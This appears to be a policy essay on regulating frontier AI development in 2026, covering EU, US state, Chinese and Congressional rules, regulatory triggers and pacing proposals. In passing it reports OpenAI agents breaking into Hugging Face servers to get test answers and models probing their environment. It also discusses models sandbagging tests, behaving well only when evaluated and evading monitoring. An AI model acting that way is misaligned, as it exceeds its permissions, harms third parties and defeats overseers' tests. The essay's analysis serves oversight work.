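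The Act has separate rules for frontier models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model can fall into this class because evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or because the European Commission decides that it has them (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 55, these risks include those from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will qualify, and it may learn this before training ends.

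These articles reach further into development than the bans do, but only for companies that plan to put a model on the EU market. The Act defines a model's provider as whoever places it on that market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed there. A developer preparing a European launch therefore has to start work on compliance early, while one that keeps its model to itself has no duties under these articles. The reporting duty also has a gap, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and a break-in that engineers contain within days may not qualify.

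The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers lets it order a company to stop a training run. A company in California that ignored the Commission's concerns about an unfinished model would risk its European sales later, so the more European customers it has, the stronger its incentive to respond.

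### The research exemption

The incidents of 2026 are the first serious test of these powers. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

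Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

OpenAI has a good argument under the second exemption, since it never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The agents' attacks on real servers arguably took the test outside the laboratory, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended this one. The exemption is much harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it misbehaved in a test, because the research did not come before the sale.

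If the companies win this argument, the Act will barely apply to the stage at which these failures arose. If the Commission wins, it will gain some authority over internal testing that the text does not clearly give it. Either way, the agents' victims can still go to the police or to court, because the exemption from the AI Act does not extend to the law on hacking.

### California and New York

California came closest to regulating training itself with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both resulted from this shift.

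Of all the laws in force, California's SB 53 most clearly applies to a model that only its developer has seen. It covers a company as soon as the company starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the business and how it handles the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. About every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

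Its definition of an incident is narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under another category, though a lawyer could dispute nearly every part of its definition. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

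Even if the reporting duty applied, it would have changed little. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so OpenAI's report would have been due in early August, more than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than California allows, and its fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this rule and brought the act close to California's.

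Neither state can refuse permission for a training run or order one to stop, but both require a company to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to halt training when a model reaches some dangerous capability, that promise becomes a legal duty. The company chooses what to promise, however, and can revise the promise as long as it publishes its reasons. A fine of $1 million is less than 1% of what a leading model costs to develop.

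### Voluntary checks in Washington

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Roll Call reported on 4 June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order days earlier to set up voluntary federal checks on AI. Much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers, who can legally decline.

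A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to the Senate in September that such arrangements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The signatories, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, want binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which would extend checks to an earlier stage that release tests miss.

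In practice the administration has gone well beyond asking. After it objected to a flaw in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's models were offline for weeks. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, could describe a Senate bill requiring approval before release as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. They also report that a White House task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

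The US government can sometimes keep a model off the market without a law that plainly authorizes it. This should trouble both developers, who have no published standard to meet and no settled route of appeal, and the public, who have no assurance that this administration will continue to object to models or that the next one will. The pressure also depends on officials knowing that a model exists, so it works best at release, when the company has to reveal the model anyway.

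CAISI's size is another limit. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's plan for compulsory federal testing would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. It suggested that, with about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

### China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider whose service could shape public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If a provider commits a serious violation, officials can order it to suspend the service. China therefore had advance regulation, with the power to stop a product, three years before the European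 Commission could enforce its rules on frontier models.

The Measures also regulate training by requiring providers to use lawfully obtained data and respect intellectual property and personal information, but they do not address how capable a model may become. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory running a powerful model internally falls outside the Measures, much as it would fall outside the rules in Europe.

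This may change. Caputo noted in 2025 that a comprehensive AI law had been circulating in draft since 2023. In November 2026 the news site ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency intended to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards would cover training, but they would not necessarily give the government the power to forbid it.

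### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law as of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan; the July version was led by Rep. Jay Obernolte | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
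| Regulator | An under secretary of commerce, who licenses private verifiers (July text) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on private verifiers | The Commerce Department, including CAISI, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies (July text) | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |
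| Power to block | Suspension of a model's development or deployment (July text) | Refusal of approval for release | Refusal of release, and emergency orders to halt |
| Reach into development | Safety plans must cover internal use; no binding federal safety standards | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal use, limits on the growth of capabilities, and required human oversight |
| Status | Introduced on 23 July; since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

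The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, then introduced the frontier provisions separately (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Their July bill still took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills.

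The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) clearly improved on the state laws in one respect. It would treat loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not it injured anyone. However, the bill's definitions do not include "loss of control", so a company could still dispute whether it had occurred.

The bill's safety test is also more permissive than it sounds. A private verifier would check whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore justify substantial risk, even to people who might not receive the cures.

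The heaviest duties would fall on companies that, over three years, both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The lighter tier, which requires a published safety plan and a yearly audit, also has a revenue test, of $50 million. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and had no revenue would fall outside both tiers, although such a developer could build a dangerous model without releasing it.

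The MONITOR Act is stricter about release. It would require a developer to get explicit approval before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a drug. That would give the administration's informal practice a legal basis, but the act would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into AI companies and is the only one of the three bills that contains development control in the full sense, including power over pace. Government staff would work inside AI developers as embedded evaluators, with lasting access much like an employee's, and would test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to observe "bounds on the rate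 of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A test before internal use would still come too late to prevent failures during training, which is when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. An evaluator already working at the company might have noticed, and might have understood the message board sooner than OpenAI's managers did, but only if the evaluator was watching training runs as well as testing finished models. During training, the required oversight and the limits on inputs would matter more than the test.

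The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Until then, the secretary could stop a dangerous project but would not have the evaluators who are supposed to find such projects. The sponsors describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An official who learned of a problem two months late, as OpenAI's leaders did, could do little with that power.

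None of these bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the other two bills have none.

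A new law could also weaken the government's ability to block dangerous models. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says it would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. This could happen because officials already get their way through informal pressure, and a statute that specifies when the government may block a model also limits when it can.

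### Which combinations the law fills

Law can address the use or the development of AI, before or after harm. Present law covers use fairly well at both stages. Before harm occurs, the EU bans some systems, China assesses public services prior to launch, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software prior to sale. After harm, companies face fines and lawsuits, such as the one against Workday.

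Current rules punish failures in AI development only in limited cases. California can fine a company that hides an incident, if the incident meets a narrow definition. The European Commission can fine a developer whose model is on the European market, and it may soon become clear whether it can do more. General law fills some of the gap, as in the American inquiries into OpenAI, but it was not written with training runs in mind.

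The critics have a point about advance rules on development, but they usually describe the problem inaccurately. The rules do apply early. A company may have to notify the EU before it finishes training a model, and tell California what risks it sees in using the model internally. But no official in either place has the authority to refuse permission to proceed. Apart from the informal American pressure on releases, the power to block a frontier model before it exists is found only in bills that have not become law.

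## Deciding which projects to control

An authority with the power to stop a training run needs a rule for choosing which runs to examine. The rule depends on a *trigger*, a measurable fact that brings a project under control, such as the size of a training run, a test result or the way a company uses a model internally. Officials must be able to observe the trigger before any harm occurs, and developers should not be able to avoid it easily, but no trigger proposed so far meets both requirements well.

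### Why a ban cannot be defined by its outcome

Some proposals for an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, published in September 2025, objects that such a ban could not take effect in time, because "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". It argues that the law should instead prohibit measurable precursors and penalise anyone who violates the prohibition, whether or not harm follows. European data protection law already takes this approach, since a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in.

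Her main model is nuclear arms control. Its rules refer to tests with any explosive yield, to 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and to missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, rather than to weapons that might end humanity. For AI, she suggests examples such as the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically.

The lawyer is right about a ban defined purely by its outcome, but a law can also prohibit creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a court can enforce that before anyone is hurt. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have done this for releases. The developer and the government would then argue about the size of the risk without an agreed way to measure it. The lawyer thinks society can tolerate vague definitions in ordinary criminal law because confusing murder with manslaughter does not end civilisation.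 She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they stay just inside tax law and, by her rough guess, get away with 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

The nuclear figures are less like bans than she implies. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a country could make a bomb from roughly eight kilograms of plutonium. Countries may hold much more than that under inspection, and inspectors use the figure to determine how small a diversion they must be able to notice. The comparison therefore supports a trigger for inspection better than a trigger for prohibition. It also has an important limit, because the computing power needed to build a given AI model falls every year, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be just as dangerous in ten years.

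### Training compute

An authority can estimate training compute before a run starts by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each chip performs per second, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at about 40% of their peak speed perform roughly 10^19 operations per second, so they take almost four months to perform 10^26 operations. The company that rents out the chips can make the same estimate.

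Caputo explains why lawmakers liked this measure. The largest training runs needed so many chips and so much energy that officials could track them, and only a few rich companies could afford them. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which roughly predict a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. A compute threshold therefore identified the models most likely to be dangerous and exempted small developers.

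Better algorithms weaken that link. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys. Leading models had improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and the remainder was algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a result takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

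10^26 / 6^*t* FLOP.

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, and it drops below 10^24 after about 2.6 years. The estimate is very uncertain, because each Llama family gives a different rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Time until under 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
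| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.5 years |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, and their full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant over time and the same for every size of run, and both assumptions may be wrong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that one measure of OpenAI's progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 4 times more efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times at 10^20. If most innovations are like that, small developers will catch up more slowly than the table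 suggests.

Some frontier models have already been trained with less compute than the best-known threshold, California's 10^26 FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than this amount, including some that set new performance records. A LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that these totals include the training that follows the main run. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. California's threshold may therefore still cover the company but miss several of its best models.

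A developer can also keep the official compute total low through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Much of the computing was done in the earlier run that produced the large model, perhaps at another company. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. A law can count earlier stages of training, and the EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute. But Caputo thinks officials would have to stretch that wording quite far to capture the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

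### Tested capabilities

An authority could ignore the size of the training run and measure what the model can do. A 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon, would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Testers might then ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare their success rates.

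A test for dangerous capabilities is closer to what lawmakers care about, and developers can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But testers have to think of the dangerous capability first, and they need a model to test. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

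*Pretraining loss* might give an earlier reading. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

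Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting loss alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. For instance, OpenAI's agents learned to probe the limits of their environment during this training.

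Comparing companies is difficult too. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit on loss. A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text very badly, and its high loss would keep it within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

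A deeper problem for any test of a finished model is that models are getting better at recognising tests. A model that can do this could deliberately do badly on capability tests, and behave well only during tests of its behaviour. Pachocki expects models to get even better at recognising tests, and expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance rises to almost 6%. Passing is then much weaker evidence of safety, although a failure still shows that the model is dangerous.

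Capability tests are easier to fix than behaviour tests because testers can train a model directly on the task, which makes an ability harder to hide. This doesn't work for behaviour, since training a model to misbehave and seeing it do so shows only that the training worked. A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can also test its model with poor tools or too little time, so an authority would need its own testers or at least its own rules for the test.

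### AI that does AI research

A law could also apply when a company uses a model to build the next one. This trigger concerns how quickly people might lose the ability to follow what is happening, whereas compute and test scores indicate how dangerous a model might be.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Such ratings may be good enough to inform the public, but a company close to a legal limit would have a reason to adjust them.

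Computing records are harder to dispute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its user, model, data and chip-hours, and publish the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, this share is 66% for a company that is not slowing down and 20% for one that is. They admit that the basic version has too many loopholes to verify a slowdown, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Somebody would still have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. The logs would show a surge in research, but not necessarily whether people or AI agents had directed it.

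None of these measures shows when automated research has become recursive self-improvement. Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes one bounded improvement from one that improves the process for producing further improvements. A lawyer could easily attack that distinction. In Lorica's own borderline case, a coding agent speeds up a training program, which is one bounded improvement but also speeds up every later experiment that uses the program. Recursion is also a property of a series of models, so an official who inspects one project sees engineers using software to build a model, and may learn only a generation later that the new model sped up work on its successor.

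A law might instead use the expected effect, a sudden acceleration in progress, as its criterion, but other things can cause that. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed the second jump to AI agents helping with research, but the cause may just have been the same advance in reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier.

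Lawmakers could avoid the term and instead name particular acts, such as letting a model start training runs or change its successor's training code without human review. Inspectors can check permissions and logs for such acts. Lawmakers would still need a standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to do this work, and Lorica doubts that a company's own assessment would be sufficient. The trigger would also miss dangers unrelated to AI research, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face to find answers to a test.

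### False alarms and missed cases

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has campaigned against the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is much smaller for most of Anthropic's models. But Sacks is right that the bill will cover more companies over time, because more of them will be able to afford a 10^25 FLOP training run each year.

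Changing the compute threshold does not solve this problem. If lawmakers leave it at 10^26 operations, increasingly capable models will fall below it. Lowering it sixfold a year to keep up with better algorithms would bring it to 10^24 in 2.6 years. The H100 cluster in the earlier example needed 25,000 chips to reach 10^26 in almost four months, and 250 chips could reach 10^24 in the same time. Many startups could afford 250 chips, so the rules could apply to them. A test based on a company's spending, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would exempt these startups, but it would also miss any company that built something dangerous cheaply.

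Triggers based on the pace of progress also produce both kinds of error. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in AI capabilities. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in spring 2024, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm. They recommend using the detector to prompt further investigation, and only together with other evidence.

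Anthropic wants to combine several measures. Radar Digital lists them as a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its part in developing new systems. The rule for combining them greatly affects how many dangerous projects the authority misses and how many safe ones it flags. Suppose each of three triggers independently misses 30% of dangerous projects and flags 20% of safe ones. If any one trigger is enough, the authority misses about 3% of dangerous projects but flags almost half of the safe ones. If all three are necessary, it flags fewer than 1% of safe projects but misses about two-thirds of the dangerous ones. Real errors would overlap, because a model that can evade one test can probably evade another, so the authority would miss more than 3% of dangerous projects even if any one trigger were enough.

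The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on what the authority does once it flags a project. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. For that purpose, a false alarm means some extra paperwork, so a low compute threshold is easy to defend. An order to stop work for months could make a developer lose its lead and delay useful products, so the authority should normally have test results or logs that point to a particular danger before issuing one. But if nobody could reverse the failure, the authority could not learn from a missed case and correct its rule, so it may have to accept stopping many safe projects.

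## National institutions that could slow or stop development

When a project crosses a trigger, someone has to decide what happens next, and the company has to obey. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four ways the United States could slow its own companies without waiting for other countries.

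### Pausing, rationing compute and holding back new models

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with the simplest option and working up to ones that are better but harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that only the company's own staff use. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would then only need to check that every chip is running a finished model for an outside customer. A company could cheat by hiding chips, or by having the finished model do AI research through the public service and bringing the results back into the company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) recommends that auditors look for the second method. The pause would last only until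 a rule that allows some training is ready.

The next option lets research that makes models more capable continue on a small share of a company's compute. The government sets minimum shares for outside customers and safety research, say 70% and 25%. Third-party auditors with extensive access inside the company check that it meets both minimums. They would often struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company used this share to improve its models, it would pay for the work and its competitors could use the results.

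A company could still try to withhold the valuable part under an exception, such as the one for code that reveals a model's design. But if the government allows no exceptions, companies may keep their best models out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if a company misused all of it, and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

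Suppose a rule requires a company with a million chips to use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety work. That leaves 50,000 for training new models, running experiments and running the AI agents that do research. Lifland and colleagues assume that some of the safety work will improve capabilities anyway, and count this as another 5% of the company's chips, or 50,000. The company then has the equivalent of 100,000 chips for improving its models. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down would have 660,000, so the rule cuts the number by about 85%.

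Progress would not necessarily slow by the same proportion. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. A percentage cap also weakens as a company buys chips. If this company quadrupled its fleet, 10% would be 400,000 chips, well over half of what it used before the rule. The government could avoid this by setting the cap in absolute terms, for instance at a tenth of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026.

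This option would not take existing AI away from anyone. A company that must use 70% of its chips to serve customers would probably have to cut its prices to attract enough customers.

Another approach is to restrict which models may do AI research. Under the version Lifland and colleagues tentatively prefer, a company could use a model for this work only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would review what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for research, and a misaligned model could not sabotage its successor's training until the nine months had passed. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little downside.

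A company could evade it by using a competitor's newer model, or by repeatedly updating an old model and insisting it was still old. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that it is hard to say when training ends, and worries that capabilities would build up with no real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

In August, Lifland and colleagues advised choosing between capping compute for AI R&D and delaying the deployment of new models. By late November, two of them thought it would be best to do both if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*).

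### A ceiling on risk

The last option is to limit the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues admit that this limit is enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Their illustration assumes that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in takeover, and that the United States could cut this to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

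The total risk allowed under a monthly limit grows with the number of months. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which roughly matches the illustration. Over 30 months, the same limit would reduce that chance to about 40%. An authority that used the limit to buy time would have to keep tightening it.

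A company could evade the limit by pressing the assessors for a lower number that nobody could prove wrong, without having to hide any chips. In August, Lifland and colleagues nevertheless considered this the ideal system if a government could run it well, because it would reward a company for using a slower but safer design and allow fast progress when there was good evidence of safety.

The project has since become warier. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues on the same blog that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with a stamp of approval. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less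 well than expected. He would prefer a compute cap or a six-month wait now, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

Westover is right about the present state of risk assessment. But the blunter rules slow safe work as well as dangerous work, and Lifland and colleagues found that most of the extra time from a constant compute cap comes at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is least valuable.

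### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he had changed his mind by September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

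He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that these governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants a law with five elements:

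1. Companies assess the risks every time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access.
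4. A significantly more capable model may not help to improve later models until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The power to block training goes well beyond the framework Anthropic published in June, whose remedies mostly concerned deployment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas.

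Amodei's waiting period is meant to avoid the problem of defining recursive self-improvement. An official checks how old the model is and whether it is doing AI research, without having to decide whether the research is "recursive". But the official still has to decide which models are significantly more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant on its own.

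OpenAI has accepted slowing down in principle. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would also slow development, but each company would enforce them on itself.

Under OpenAI's June legislative plan, government testers could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a company could go ahead with a release if the testers missed a deadline.

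### What Anthropic has done without a law

Anthropic has already taken some steps of its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

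The company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move more people to security work, and that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The training delay does very little to slow AI, so the better argument for it is the security work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his model understates the effect slightly. A six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues in the meantime, and the delayed run can start with better algorithms. In his earlier article on compute records, Lifland calls these unused improvements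 a "software overhang". They can produce a burst of progress when training resumes, and somebody might steal them before then.

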